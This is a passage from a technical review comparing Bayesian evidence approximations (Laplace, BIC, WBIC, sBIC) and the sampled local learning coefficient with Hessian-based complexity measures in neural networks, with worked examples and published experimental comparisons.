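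The repaired formula shows how this can happen. At a fixed solution, lowering ρ from 100 to 0.001 adds ½ log 100,000 ≈ 5.8 nats to the penalty for every eigenvalue with n·h_i well above 100. For a network with 100,000 such eigenvalues, the penalty grows by about 576,000 nats, or 11.5 nats for each of the 50,000 training images. Guessing uniformly among 100 classes gives a loss of only 4.6 nats per image, so the penalty can outweigh any difference in fit.

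Optimising the precision did not reliably restore a positive correlation. With a single precision for the whole network, the correlation was still negative among the convolutional networks and became positive only when the residual networks were included. A separate precision for each layer worked better. Lotfi and colleagues point out that there is no general rule for how many precisions to optimise, so they reject the advice to simply choose the network with the higher evidence.

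Some of the Laplace estimate's error comes from including only one peak of the posterior. In one example, the data have mean sin(w) and the prior on w is uniform between −α and α. Widening the prior includes more values of w that fit equally well, so the exact evidence stays roughly constant. The Laplace estimate includes only one peak and multiplies it by the prior density, 1/(2α), so it falls as α grows.

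A second objection applies even to exact evidence, because it includes the predictions a model makes before it has seen much data. Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies. A model with three frequencies had a log evidence of 53.8, compared with 28.9 for a model with all nine, although the larger model fitted the true function much better. On average over random orderings of the data, the larger model predicted the next point better after about 50 points, but its total evidence did not exceed the smaller model's until about 297.

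As a remedy, Lotfi and colleagues propose the conditional marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the last n − k examples given the first k. Its negative logarithm is the free energy at n minus the free energy at k, so the complexity penalty becomes roughly λ log(n/k) and the constant terms from the prior cancel. In their experiments, this score correlated positively with test accuracy at both high and low prior precision. They also estimated it with SGLD samples, which avoids the Laplace approximation.

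The Gaussian approximation can also give poor predictions. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes severe underfitting as a known problem of Laplace approximations, and adds that they can be unstable because they depend on the parameterisation.

The hyperbola ab = 1 shows one cause of the underfitting. Near (1, 1), the Gauss–Newton matrix has no curvature in the direction (1, −1), so the approximate posterior keeps the full prior variance of 1 in that direction. A step of length t in that direction gives ab = 1 − t²/2, because the straight line leaves the curved set of minima. At n = 10⁴, random steps with this variance raise the total loss by 3,750 nats on average. The same work mentions a remedy, which is to predict with a linearised network, where a step along (1, −1) does not change the prediction.

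### Replacing d/2

When BIC fails in a singular model, the cause is usually its parameter count. *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (2026) studies the problem in linear models with Gaussian noise, where the evidence can be computed exactly. If such a model has 100 coefficients but its inputs vary in only 10 independent directions, BIC's penalty is 50 log n, while the correct leading term is 5 log n. With a Gaussian prior and known noise variance, the repaired Laplace formula is exact because the exponent is quadratic.

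Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues warn that using the wrong growth rate can lead to choosing the wrong model, as it does with y = abx. Suppose n = 10⁴ and fitting the product ab raises the log-likelihood by 6 nats over a model that always predicts zero. BIC subtracts a penalty of 9.21 nats from this gain, so it favours the zero model by about 25 to 1. The exact evidence favours abx by about 11 to 1.

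Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, proposed a replacement, WBIC, that can be computed without knowing λ. WBIC is the average of nL_n(w) over the whole posterior at inverse temperature β = 1/log n, the same value used to sample the LLC estimate λ̂. This average exceeds the minimum of nL_n by about λ log n. Around a single solution w*, nL_n(w*) + λ̂ log n is a local version of WBIC.

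WBIC reproduces the leading terms of the free energy but not all the smaller ones. According to Lau and colleagues, the local version has a random error of order √(λ log n/2). For λ = 1,000 and a million examples, the error is about 83 nats, compared with a λ log n penalty of 13,816 nats. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) cites Watanabe's result that the expected value of WBIC differs from the λ log n form by a bounded amount.

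WBIC also lacks the log log n term. In the noise-free version of y = abx, its penalty is 3.52 at n = 10⁴, close to the exact value of 3.15. At n = 10⁸, its penalty is 8.13 and the exact value is 7.14, and the gap continues to grow slowly.

*Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Friel, McKeone et al., 2015) found that WBIC generally performs adequately with informative priors but can overestimate the evidence, particularly in small samples. A one-parameter model with a minimum at zero and h = 1 shows why a vague prior can lead to overestimation. With n = 100 and ρ = 1, the exact penalty is 2.31 and WBIC gives 2.20. With ρ = 0.0001, the exact penalty rises to 6.91, but WBIC gives only 2.30. The data dominate the tempered posterior in both cases, so the average loss hardly reflects the width of the prior.

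If theorists have already worked out λ, we can put it into the penalty directly. But λ depends on the true distribution, which is unknown. For y = abx, m is 2 if the true function is zero and 1 otherwise, and in many models λ changes as well. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, call this a paradox of circular reasoning, because we need to know the truth to compute the score that is supposed to help us find it.

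sBIC resolves the circularity by averaging. For the candidate and each simpler model it contains, sBIC computes the approximate evidence that would be correct if the true distribution lay in that model, which is the maximum likelihood times n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1). It then averages these values, weighting each model by its own estimated evidence and prior probability. Because the average includes the candidate itself, the candidate's evidence appears on both sides of the equation, which has a unique positive solution.

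For y = abx at n = 10⁴, the two values are 0.092 if the true function is zero and 0.010 if it is not, taking the maximum likelihood as 1. If the zero model fits equally well and has the same prior probability, the candidate's evidence E satisfies

E = (0.092 + 0.010·E)/(1 + E).

The solution is E ≈ 0.086, a penalty of 2.46 nats. If the data strongly favour a non-zero product, the weight shifts to the second value and the penalty approaches ½ log n = 4.61.

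Drton and Plummer designed sBIC for problems such as choosing the number of components in a mixture or the rank in reduced-rank regression, where the list of simpler models is short. sBIC requires λ and m, or usable bounds on them, for every model on the list. For most deep networks those values are unknown, whereas WBIC needs only samples from the tempered posterior.

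## Effective parameter counts and what the sampler measures

WBIC and the sampled LLC estimate λ̂ both average the loss over sampled parameters. If the loss near the minimum is exactly quadratic, the Hessian eigenvalues determine this average, so a short formula can replace the sampler. The formula gives half of MacKay's effective parameter count.

### MacKay's effective parameter count

For a scale τ > 0, the count is

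N(τ) = Σ h_i/(h_i + τ).

An eigenvalue far above τ adds almost 1, an eigenvalue equal to τ adds ½, and one far below τ adds about h_i/τ.

In Bayesian terms, N(τ) is the number of parameters that the data determine. With n examples and a Gaussian prior of precision ρ, the posterior precision along the i-th eigenvector is n·h_i + ρ. The data contribute a fraction n·h_i/(n·h_i + ρ) of that precision, and these fractions add up to N(ρ/n).

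MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, used this count to interpret how Bayesian inference sets the strength of a prior, and credited the framework to Gull and Skilling. The rule follows from the repaired Laplace formula. Minimising that free energy over ρ, while ignoring any change in the eigenvalues, gives

ρ = N(ρ/n)/‖w*‖².

If the data determined every parameter, the best prior precision would be d/‖w*‖², the inverse of the mean squared weight. But the prior pulls the undetermined weights to zero, so their small size is not evidence for a narrow prior. The rule therefore replaces d with N.

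Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, revived the effective parameter count for deep networks and related it to how much the data narrow the posterior. Along each eigenvector the variance falls from 1/ρ to 1/(n·h_i + ρ), and the total reduction is N(ρ/n)/ρ. They also prove that in a linear model with k parameters and n < k examples, the posterior variance equals the prior variance in k − n directions. The count therefore cannot exceed the number of examples.

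In their main experiment, Maddox and colleagues trained ResNet18 image classifiers of increasing width on CIFAR-100. As the width grew, the test loss fell, rose and fell again, a pattern called double descent. Once the networks were wide enough to fit the training data, the effective parameter count fell along with the test loss, although the number of parameters kept growing. They also varied depth and width separately in convolutional networks. Among those with low training loss, a lower effective parameter count went with a lower test loss, and wide but shallow networks had high counts and overfitted.

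These results support the count as a predictor of generalisation, but they do not show that it measures λ. The count changes when the weights are rescaled, so Maddox and colleagues compare only models with the same parameterisation. As Muta and Imaizumi note, the count is at most the Hessian rank, which is at most 2λ. Half the count is therefore a lower bound on λ at every scale τ.

### Sampling a quadratic loss

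The sampler's target distribution has the form of a Bayesian posterior. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the spring as a Gaussian prior centred at w*, whose inverse variance is the localisation strength γ. Suppose the training loss rises by exactly ½h_i t_i² for a step t_i along the i-th eigenvector. The target density is then proportional to

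exp(−½ Σ (nβh_i + γ)t_i²).

This is a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβh_i + γ) in direction i, so that direction raises the average loss by ½h_i/(nβh_i + γ). Multiplying by nβ and summing gives

λ̂ = ½ Σ nβh_i/(nβh_i + γ) = ½·N(γ/(nβ)).

If γ is much smaller than nβ times the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, every curved direction contributes ½ and λ̂ is half the Hessian rank. If γ is much larger than nβ times the largest eigenvalue, we can drop nβh_i from the denominator, and

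λ̂ ≈ nβ·Tr(H)/(2γ).

The estimator λ̂ thus gives half the rank at one extreme and a multiple of the trace at the other, where it is a rescaled version of the PAC-Bayes flatness measure.

A Hessian with 10 eigenvalues at 100, 90 at 1 and 900 at 10⁻⁴ has a trace of about 1,090, and half its rank is 500. The table shows how much each group of eigenvalues contributes to λ̂ when nβ = 1,000.

| γ | 10 eigenvalues at 100 | 90 eigenvalues at 1 | 900 eigenvalues at 10⁻⁴ | λ̂ | nβ·Tr(H)/(2γ) |
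|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 5.0 | 45.0 | 445.5 | 495.5 | 545,000,000 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 45.0 | 40.9 | 90.9 | 545,000 |
| 10³ | 4.95 | 22.5 | 0.045 | 27.5 | 545 |
| 10⁶ | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.00005 | 0.50 | 0.545 |

The 900 smallest eigenvalues make up nine tenths of the rank but less than a ten-thousandth of the trace. With γ = 1 the estimate is 90.9, less than a fifth of half the rank (500), even though the sampler has made no error. The estimate is low because γ is too large for most of the weakly curved directions to count in full.

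Each direction's contribution follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against log γ. As γ increases, the contribution falls from ½ to 0, passing ¼ at γ = nβh_i. The drop from 90% to 10% of its full value spans a factor of 81 in γ, so a plot of λ̂ against log γ shows only a smoothed version of the Hessian spectrum.

Statisticians have long used a quantity closely related to λ̂. *Bayesian measures of model complexity and fit* (Spiegelhalter, Best and colleagues, 2002) defines an effective number of parameters, p_D, as the posterior average of the deviance minus the deviance at the posterior mean. The deviance is 2nL_n(w) up to a constant, so at β = 1, p_D equals 2λ̂ if w* is the posterior mean. Patrick Breheny's lecture notes show that for linear regression, p_D has the same form as MacKay's count.

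In singular models, p_D can fail because it uses the posterior mean as its reference point. In the earlier model y = abx, with n = 10⁴ and true function y = x, flipping the signs of both a and b leaves the predictions unchanged, so the posterior mean is a = b = 0, where the model predicts zero. The deviance there is 10,000 above its minimum, while its posterior average is only about 1 above, so p_D is about −10,000. λ̂ avoids this failure by measuring from a trained solution w*.

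### The slope of the free energy

λ̂ has a useful interpretation for any loss, quadratic or not. Write t = nβ and define

F(t) = −log ∫ exp(−t·(L_n(w) − L_n(w*)) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²) dw.

Differentiating with respect to log t gives

dF/d(log t) = t·E[L_n(w) − L_n(w*)] = λ̂.

The sampled estimate is the slope of a free energy at one value of nβ, whereas λ is the limit of this slope for an ideal loss as nβ goes to infinity.

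The repaired Laplace formula has the penalty ½ Σ log(1 + n·h_i/ρ). With the solution and its eigenvalues fixed, the slope of this penalty in log n is

½ Σ n·h_i/(n·h_i + ρ),

which is the formula for λ̂ with n in place of nβ and ρ in place of γ. So for a quadratic loss, sampling adds nothing to what Laplace evidence already contains. In the example spectrum with ρ = 1, doubling n from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the penalty by 74 nats. The asymptotic rule (r/2) log n would predict 347 nats, because it treats the 900 weak directions as if the data had already determined them.

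When the multiplicity m is greater than 1, the slope approaches λ slowly. Cullen and colleagues derive the correction:

λ̂ ≈ λ − (m − 1)/log(nβ).

One suggestion is to measure λ̂ at several temperatures, plot it against 1/log(nβ) and extrapolate to 1/log(nβ) = 0. The loss ½a²b² shows how much this can help. At the origin, λ = ½ and m = 2, but the Hessian is zero, so the quadratic formula predicts λ̂ = 0. With γ = 1, the exact integral gives λ̂ = 0.38 at nβ = 1,000 and 0.42 at nβ = 72,000. A straight line through these two values gives 0.49 at 1/log(nβ) = 0.

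### Directions that are not quadratic

A direction without curvature can still contribute to λ̂. Suppose the loss along one coordinate is w^(2k) and ignore the spring. The density is proportional to exp(−nβw^(2k)), and integration by parts shows that the average of

w·d(nβw^(2k))/dw

is exactly 1. This expression equals 2k·nβw^(2k), so

nβ·E[w^(2k)] = 1/(2k).

When the localizing term is weak enough, the sampler's estimate is ½ for a quadratic direction, ¼ for w⁴ and 1/6 for w⁶. These are the correct contributions to λ, and they don't depend on nβ. The Hessian formula gives zero for w⁴ and w⁶. The sampler therefore measures the part of λ that comes from the residual function, which half the Hessian rank leaves out.

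How weak the spring must be depends on the power of w. For w⁴, the average of w² is about 0.34/√(nβ), so the spring starts to dominate once γ is well above √(nβ), which is 32 when nβ = 1,000. Above that, the contribution falls as 3nβ/γ², while that of a quadratic direction falls only as 1/γ, so a stiff spring suppresses the higher-order directions first.

The sampler and the Hessian can also disagree at a nondegenerate minimum. For the loss hw² + w⁴ with h = 10⁻⁴, the second derivative at zero is positive, so λ = ½. With γ negligible, half of MacKay's count is also ½. But the quadratic term exceeds the quartic term only for |w| < 0.01, where both are below 10⁻⁸. The table gives λ̂ without a spring.

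| nβ | λ̂ |
|---|---|
| 10³ | 0.25 |
| 10⁶ | 0.27 |
| 10⁸ | 0.37 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.49 |

At nβ = 1,000, a typical sample has |w| around 0.1, where the quartic term is about 100 times the quadratic one, so the sampler is effectively measuring a w⁴ loss. With the standard choice β = 1/log n, reaching nβ = 10⁸ would take about two billion examples. The earlier loss (ab − c)² with c = 0.001 behaves similarly. At nβ far below 1/c² = 10⁶, sampling can hardly distinguish its regular minimum from the crossing at c = 0.

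The Hessian gives the true exponent λ, which describes volumes at losses below 10⁻⁸. The sampler is more useful for the free energy with a million examples, because it correctly gives the relevant slope, which is close to ¼.

### How the settings change the estimate

Cullen and colleagues varied only the sampler's γ and step size η on one trained network, and their estimates changed by orders of magnitude. At each step size they found a log-linear relationship between γ and the estimate, which they attribute to the rapid growth of parameter volume as the sampler becomes less localised. They conclude that estimates are comparable only when the settings stay fixed.

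The quadratic formula offers a simpler explanation for the effect of γ. In the three-group spectrum, raising γ from 1 to 10⁶ divides λ̂ by about 180 without any degenerate geometry. How λ̂ falls between the two limits depends on how the eigenvalues are spread. If they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, λ̂ falls linearly with log γ. In the trace limit, log λ̂ falls linearly with log γ instead.

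For a quadratic loss, the formula implies that multiplying γ by 10 can reduce λ̂ by at most a factor of 10. A steeper drop from a well-equilibrated sampler would be evidence of higher-order terms in the loss.

A stiff spring also makes λ̂ depend on the parameterisation. The equivalent solutions (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) of the earlier loss (ab − 1)² both have λ = ½, but their non-zero Hessian eigenvalues are 4 and about 200. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 10⁴, the quadratic formula gives λ̂ = 0.14 at the first and 0.48 at the second. With γ = 1, both values are 0.50. Unlike the Hessian trace, λ does not depend on the parameterisation, but λ̂ shares this invariance only when the spring is weak.

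The dependence on step size needs another explanation, because η does not appear in the formula. In the SGLD update, write a_i = nβh_i + γ for the total stiffness in direction i. For a small step size, a chain that starts at w* has variance

(1 − e^(−ηT·a_i))/a_i

in that direction after T steps. A stiff direction soon reaches its final variance of 1/a_i. In a soft direction the variance is still close to ηT, as in a random walk with no restoring force. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) describes a similar pattern in ordinary SGD near a critical point, where sharp directions stay confined and nearly flat ones keep spreading.

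A chain of T steps therefore behaves roughly as if it had an extra spring of stiffness 1/(ηT). This stiffness is often larger than γ in published experiments. Cullen and colleagues use γ = 5 and run 700 steps of size 10⁻⁴, so 1/(ηT) is about 14. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses γ = 0.01 and 4,000 steps of size 5 × 10⁻⁵, so 1/(ηT) is 5, or 500 times γ. Both set nβ = 30, so γ alone would put the scale above which eigenvalues are counted at 0.17 in the first study and 0.0003 in the second. The short chains remove most of this difference.

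*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports five experiments that use γ of 1 or 5 and values of 1/(ηT) from 0.5 to 50, so the balance can vary widely within one project.

A longer burn-in may not reveal the problem. For the three-group spectrum with nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, the largest eigenvalue makes SGLD unstable at step sizes above 4 × 10⁻⁵. With η = 10⁻⁶, the expected estimate is 34 after 1,000 steps. After 5,000 it is 50, which is half the number of strongly curved directions, and over the next 15,000 steps it rises by only 1. Individual draws fluctuate by about 7, so the loss appears to have levelled off. But after a million steps the expected estimate is 77 and still rising towards 91.

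Adaptive samplers, such as the RMSProp variant that Hitchcock and Hoogland tested, can reduce this conflict by taking smaller steps in steep directions and larger ones in flat directions.

The choice of nβ also limits λ̂, which is defined as nβ times the average rise in loss. The formula of Cullen and colleagues gives λ = 80,896 for the generalising solution of their main network. At nβ = 30, an estimate that large would require the loss to rise by about 2,700 on average, whereas a network that always outputs zero has a squared error of only 1 per example. Parameters with such a high loss are not in the neighbourhood of the solution, so a local sampler at this temperature cannot return the theoretical value even if the formula is right.

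Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, obtained estimates closer to theory. In networks with about 500 to 8,000 neurons, their estimates differed from the predictions for an idealised network by a roughly constant factor of less than 2. The estimates were also linear in the modulus p. The quadratic formula would produce a constant factor if the sampler's settings left out a similar share of the curved directions at every size. The estimates could then remain linear in p even though their absolute values were wrong.

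### Testing for more than curvature

When λ̂ and the Hessian trace rise and fall together during training, the sampler's settings may be the cause. With a strong localizing term or a short chain, λ̂ is approximately proportional to the trace for any smooth loss at a minimum with non-zero curvature. The agreement is then evidence that the sampler measures mostly curvature, but it is little evidence about whether curvature determines λ.

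The quadratic formula may provide a way to separate the two, though this is an inference from the derivation and not an established procedure. A researcher could measure the Hessian spectrum at a trained solution, use it to predict λ̂ at several values of γ, and compare the predictions with the sampler's estimates at the same values. Cullen and colleagues did the sampling half of this experiment, but they explained their results with a volume argument instead of comparing them with the network's eigenvalues.

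The example would show a gap if the loss were exactly w⁴ in each of the 900 weak directions. The Hessian would then have rank 100, and λ would be 50 + 900/4 = 275.

| γ | λ̂ predicted from the Hessian | λ̂ from ideal sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 272.6 |
| 10³ | 27.5 | 30.1 |
| 10⁶ | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At γ = 10⁶ the prediction is almost exact, even though the Hessian does not capture most of λ. At γ = 1 the gap is 223, close to the 225 that the quartic directions contribute to λ. Someone who tested only large values of γ would wrongly conclude that the Hessian was sufficient.

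Several errors could produce a false gap or hide a real one. An unfinished chain lowers the sampled value, so the experimenter should check that doubling the chain length or halving the step size leaves the estimate unchanged. An incomplete spectrum lowers the prediction. Maddox and colleagues use the Lanczos method to compute only the leading eigenvalues, because the small ones add little to the count at the scale they use, but this approximation fails at small γ. In the original three-group spectrum, the top 100 eigenvalues give a prediction of 50.0 at γ = 1 instead of the correct 90.9, so a purely quadratic loss would appear to have a large higher-order part.

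The test does not need the individual eigenvalues, because

N(τ) = Tr[H(H + τI)⁻¹].

Hutchinson's random vectors can estimate this trace if we solve the linear system (H + τI)x = v for each vector v, which again takes only Hessian-vector products. The smaller τ is, the more products each solution needs. The Hessians of trained networks also tend to have some slightly negative eigenvalues, so γ must be large enough to keep nβh_i + γ positive in every direction, as the Gaussian calculation requires.

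A gap between the Hessian prediction and the sampler's estimate shows that the loss is not quadratic over the distances the sampler travels. This can happen even at a regular minimum. For the loss 10⁻⁴w² + w⁴ at nβ = 1,000, the Hessian prediction is 0.50 at γ = 0.001 and 0.08 at γ = 1, while ideal sampling gives 0.25 at both. Because the prediction is too high at the smaller γ and too low at the larger, it agrees with the sampler by accident at some value in between.

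## Measured comparisons in trained networks

Several studies measured a Hessian quantity, usually the trace, and the sampled LLC estimate λ̂ on the same networks. Two measures can agree in how they rank networks or parts of a network, in when they rise and fall during training, or in value. The trace can agree with λ̂ only in ranking and timing, because its size depends on the scale of the weights. Half the Hessian rank and half of MacKay's effective parameter count can also agree with λ̂ in value.

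The true LLC is known for the deep linear networks on which Lau and colleagues tested the sampler, but not for most of these networks. If the trace and λ̂ disagree, that alone does not show which is wrong. The most useful comparisons therefore add independent evidence, such as what each part of the network does.

### Attention heads in a small language model

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed comparison in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They studied a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to the current one. The model trained for about 50,000 steps on the Pile, a large text collection.

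They estimated each head's LLC by sampling only that head's weights while holding all the others fixed. They used nβ = 30, γ = 200, a step size of 10⁻³ and four chains of 200 steps each, with no burn-in.

Training goes through five stages. In the first, the model learns which tokens tend to follow each other. In the second, it learns longer common phrases, some with gaps. In the third, some heads begin to attend to the previous token. In the fourth, two induction heads form. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. In the fifth, the model converges.

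The λ̂ curves of the 16 heads start out similar and then separate. Automatic clustering sorted the curves into groups that matched the types of head previously identified from behaviour. In the second layer, heads with a higher final λ̂ tended to have memorised more phrases.

Wang and colleagues estimated the Hessian trace using 100 text samples and 50 random vectors. The trace was easier to set up than λ̂ because using fewer samples or vectors only made it noisier. For the whole model, the trace changed between the first and second stages and between the third and fourth, but it did not separate the second stage from the third. After the fourth stage, λ̂ mostly stopped rising while the trace continued to rise.

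The trace of each head's block of the Hessian showed some of the same structure as λ̂. In the first layer, the traces of the two previous-token heads stayed on a plateau until their connection to the induction heads was strongest. The traces of the phrase heads all peaked around the end of the second or third stage, and a head that attends to the current token stood out by the size of its trace. In the second layer, the trace of one induction head peaked later than the others, but the trace of the other induction head resembled that of a phrase head. The λ̂ curves clearly distinguished both induction heads.

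The traces were also unstable, so real peaks were often hard to tell from noise. On computer code, the traces were too noisy to interpret. The two induction heads had nearly identical λ̂ values on ordinary text but different values on code. The head with the higher value on code mattered more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

At the end of training, however, ranking the heads by trace gave a similar order to ranking them by λ̂. So did an ablation test, in which the researchers replaced a head's output with its output on another input and measured the rise in loss. The trace would have been enough to rank the heads of this finished model, but a poor guide to when the heads changed.

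Wang and colleagues consider the agreement informative because the two methods are so different. The trace uses second derivatives at one point, while λ̂ uses gradients at many points. This makes a shared numerical error less likely, but curvature alone should produce some agreement. Under the quadratic formula for λ̂ at these settings, an eigenvalue of about 7 contributes half as much as a very large one, and eigenvalues much smaller than 7 contribute in proportion to their size, as they do in the trace.

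The whole-model λ̂ may also be inaccurate. On a quadratic loss, SGLD at these settings is unstable in any direction with a Hessian eigenvalue above about 127, and the largest eigenvalue over training was about 5,000. At the checkpoints with the highest curvature, the sampler could not have drawn accurately from its intended distribution. Individual heads may have had smaller eigenvalues.

### Fisher trace and approximate rank

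Wang and colleagues measured the Fisher trace and the Hessian rank only for the whole model, so neither can show which heads differ.

They estimated the Fisher trace by computing the Hessian trace on text the model generated at each checkpoint, since the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian of the loss on data drawn from the model itself. Each estimate used 30 samples and five random vectors. The Fisher trace curve had much the same shape as the Hessian trace curve but was noisier, partly because each checkpoint needed new text. They did not pursue the Fisher trace further.

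The rank, counted as the number of Hessian eigenvalues above a threshold, was harder to estimate. This count is the sum of a step function over the eigenvalues. If a polynomial p approximates the step function, Tr p(H) approximates the count, and Hutchinson's method can estimate this trace from Hessian-vector products with random vectors. Wang and colleagues used a polynomial of degree 100, three text samples and one random vector.

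The rank of the Hessian was estimated with two different eigenvalue thresholds. A fixed threshold of 500 keeps the definition of the rank the same at every checkpoint, but the polynomial then has to cover the largest eigenvalues of the whole run, which makes it too coarse for the early checkpoints. A threshold of 7% of the largest eigenvalue at each checkpoint improves the resolution when the eigenvalues are small, but it changes the definition of the rank during training.

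With the fixed threshold, the rank curve somewhat resembled the trace but barely moved early in training. With the adaptive threshold, it had no clear interpretation. Both curves varied little compared with their height. Wang and colleagues called the results inconclusive because the rank depended heavily on the estimation settings and did not show stage boundaries that appeared in other measures. They could not tell whether the problem was the rank itself or their estimate of it.

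The rank estimate may be unreliable. If the polynomial equals 0.001 instead of 0 for eigenvalues near zero, 3 million such eigenvalues add about 3,000 to the count. Such an offset could explain why the curves were so flat. The fixed threshold was also about 75 times the eigenvalue that gets half weight in λ̂, so the rank left out many directions that contributed to λ̂.

Wang and colleagues suggest testing the rank on a model small enough to compute every eigenvalue but large enough to develop in stages. They also suggest choosing the threshold by how much dropping the smaller eigenvalues would change the loss.

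### Stages in a regression transformer

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) identified the five training stages in an earlier analysis of the same run, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They argue that the Hessian's trace, largest eigenvalues and rank all miss important aspects of degeneracy.

They also tested the trace and the largest eigenvalues, but on a different model, a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that predicts the next output of a random linear function from examples. They computed the Hessian quantities on a batch of 1,024 examples and estimated λ̂ from ten chains of 5,000 steps, discarding the first 1,000.

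The curvature and λ̂ rose together at the start of the second stage. From about step 20,000 the curvature fell while λ̂ kept rising. Both fell early in the third stage, but the curvature began to rise again at about step 120,000. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the Hessian quantities did not reveal three of the four stage boundaries.

This test favours λ̂, because the stage boundaries are by definition the points where the smoothed λ̂ curve levels off. A measure with different timing would miss those points even if it followed some other real change in the network. The stages do have independent support, since most coincide with changes in the model's behaviour or internal structure, and two of the four boundaries are also clearly visible in the loss.

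Hoogland and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the weight that the trace gives to the largest eigenvalues. The quadratic formula supports this explanation. At their settings, each eigenvalue far above 1 adds almost exactly ½ to λ̂, so increasing it further would raise the trace but barely change λ̂. The experiment is therefore not evidence against curvature measures in general. Half of MacKay's effective parameter count limits each eigenvalue's contribution in the same way, and it might have followed λ̂ much more closely than the trace did.

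### Natural gradient descent and SGD

In *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD*, Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) compared natural gradient descent (NGD) with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). NGD multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which lengthens steps in directions with little curvature. They expected this to move NGD out of degenerate regions and towards solutions with a higher LLC.

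The experiments used fully connected networks of various sizes and a small convolutional network, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). λ̂ was higher for NGD than for ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) across a range of network sizes. In the run that compared both measures over time, the trace was also higher for NGD.

In practice, NGD adds a constant to the diagonal of the Fisher matrix to keep the inverse stable. A larger constant makes NGD behave more like SGD, and λ̂ was also lower when the constant was larger. In another experiment, Saghir and colleagues trained a network with SGD until λ̂ had settled, then continued from the same point with each optimiser. λ̂ often rose after the switch to NGD. Raising the SGD learning rate a hundredfold did not raise λ̂, so larger steps alone do not seem to explain the increase. The plots for this experiment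 show λ̂ but not the trace.

The two measures agreed about the optimisers but had different timing. λ̂ levelled off during training under both optimisers, while the trace kept falling.

Growing confidence is one possible reason for the Hessian trace to fall while λ̂ hardly changes. In a classifier with two classes, an output with probability p contributes to the curvature in proportion to p(1 − p), which falls from 0.09 at p = 0.9 to 0.0099 at p = 0.99. If the network's confidence rose this much on every example, the trace could fall by a factor of about nine without any direction becoming flat. λ̂ would hardly change as long as the eigenvalues stayed well above the scale set by the quadratic term that keeps the sampler near the trained weights.

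The Hessian trace is weaker evidence about the optimisers because NGD and SGD may end with different levels of confidence or different weight scales, and either difference could change the trace. The estimated local learning coefficient, λ̂, is less sensitive to both, but only if the penalty that keeps the sampler near the trained weights is weak.

### Before and after grokking

Cullen and colleagues tracked both measures through grokking in their modular addition networks. They averaged the curves over 100 random seeds and used 100 random vectors to estimate each trace.

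λ̂ and the trace both peaked before the jump in validation accuracy and fell afterwards. Once the training and validation accuracies had levelled off, the curves separated. λ̂ continued to fall until it reached a plateau, but the trace began to rise.

Up to the end of grokking, the Hessian trace would have worked about as well as λ̂ for timing the transition. The two separate later, which suggests that λ̂ was not merely tracking the trace, as it could have if the sampler's localizing term were too strong or its chain too short.

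Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay continues to simplify the network after it has generalised, while making the remaining directions steeper. The earlier example of a quadratic network with a spare unit shows how this could happen. That network has four inputs, two hidden units and one output, but only one hidden unit is needed to fit the target. The two units can be identical copies that each produce half of the output, or one can produce all of it while the other has zero weights. In both cases, the incoming and outgoing weights are balanced to minimise the total squared weight. In the table, the loss is the sum of squared errors in the matrix Q, and the target has size 1.

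| | Two equal copies | One working unit |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | 2.38 | 1.89 |
| λ | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| Hessian trace | 15.1 | 19.0 |

Weight decay favours the single working unit because its weights are smaller overall. Moving from two copies to one working unit lowers λ but raises the trace by 26%, even though the network computes the same function throughout.

This mechanism can explain at most part of what happens in the modular addition networks. Their final λ̂ grows with the number of hidden units, which suggests that many units stay active after grokking.

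The curvature of larger language models can also rise late in training. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) tracked the Fisher trace in 33 components of a model over 154 checkpoints. In a first-layer feed-forward block, half the Fisher trace fell from 5.9 at the start to 0.064 at step 32,000, then tripled to 0.19 by step 143,000. In one attention head, it fell from 0.17 to 0.026 by step 8,000, then doubled. The paper measures the weights on a fixed scale taken from the final checkpoint, so a changing scale did not cause the late rise. The trace alone cannot show whether these components became more complex or the loss only became steeper around their weights.

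### Comparing values

A measure can match λ in value only if it is on the same scale. Muta and Imaizumi compared 2λ̂ with the Hessian eigenvalues in GELU and ReLU networks whose weights they set by hand, without training, so that each network computed the zero function. The networks had three inputs, one output, and either one hidden layer of five or ten units or five hidden layers of three to seven units.

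The experiment used five constructed solutions for each architecture. In the first, every unit in the last hidden layer has a zero outgoing weight. In each later solution, one more of these units has zero incoming weights and a random outgoing weight instead. The λ̂ estimates used 1,024 Gaussian inputs, γ = 1, and 2,500 SGLD steps, of which the first 750 were discarded.

Muta and Imaizumi treat the true values for these networks as unknown, but for the GELU network with five hidden units we can work out the first three by hand.

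| Units with zero incoming weights | Hessian rank | 2λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 7.5 |

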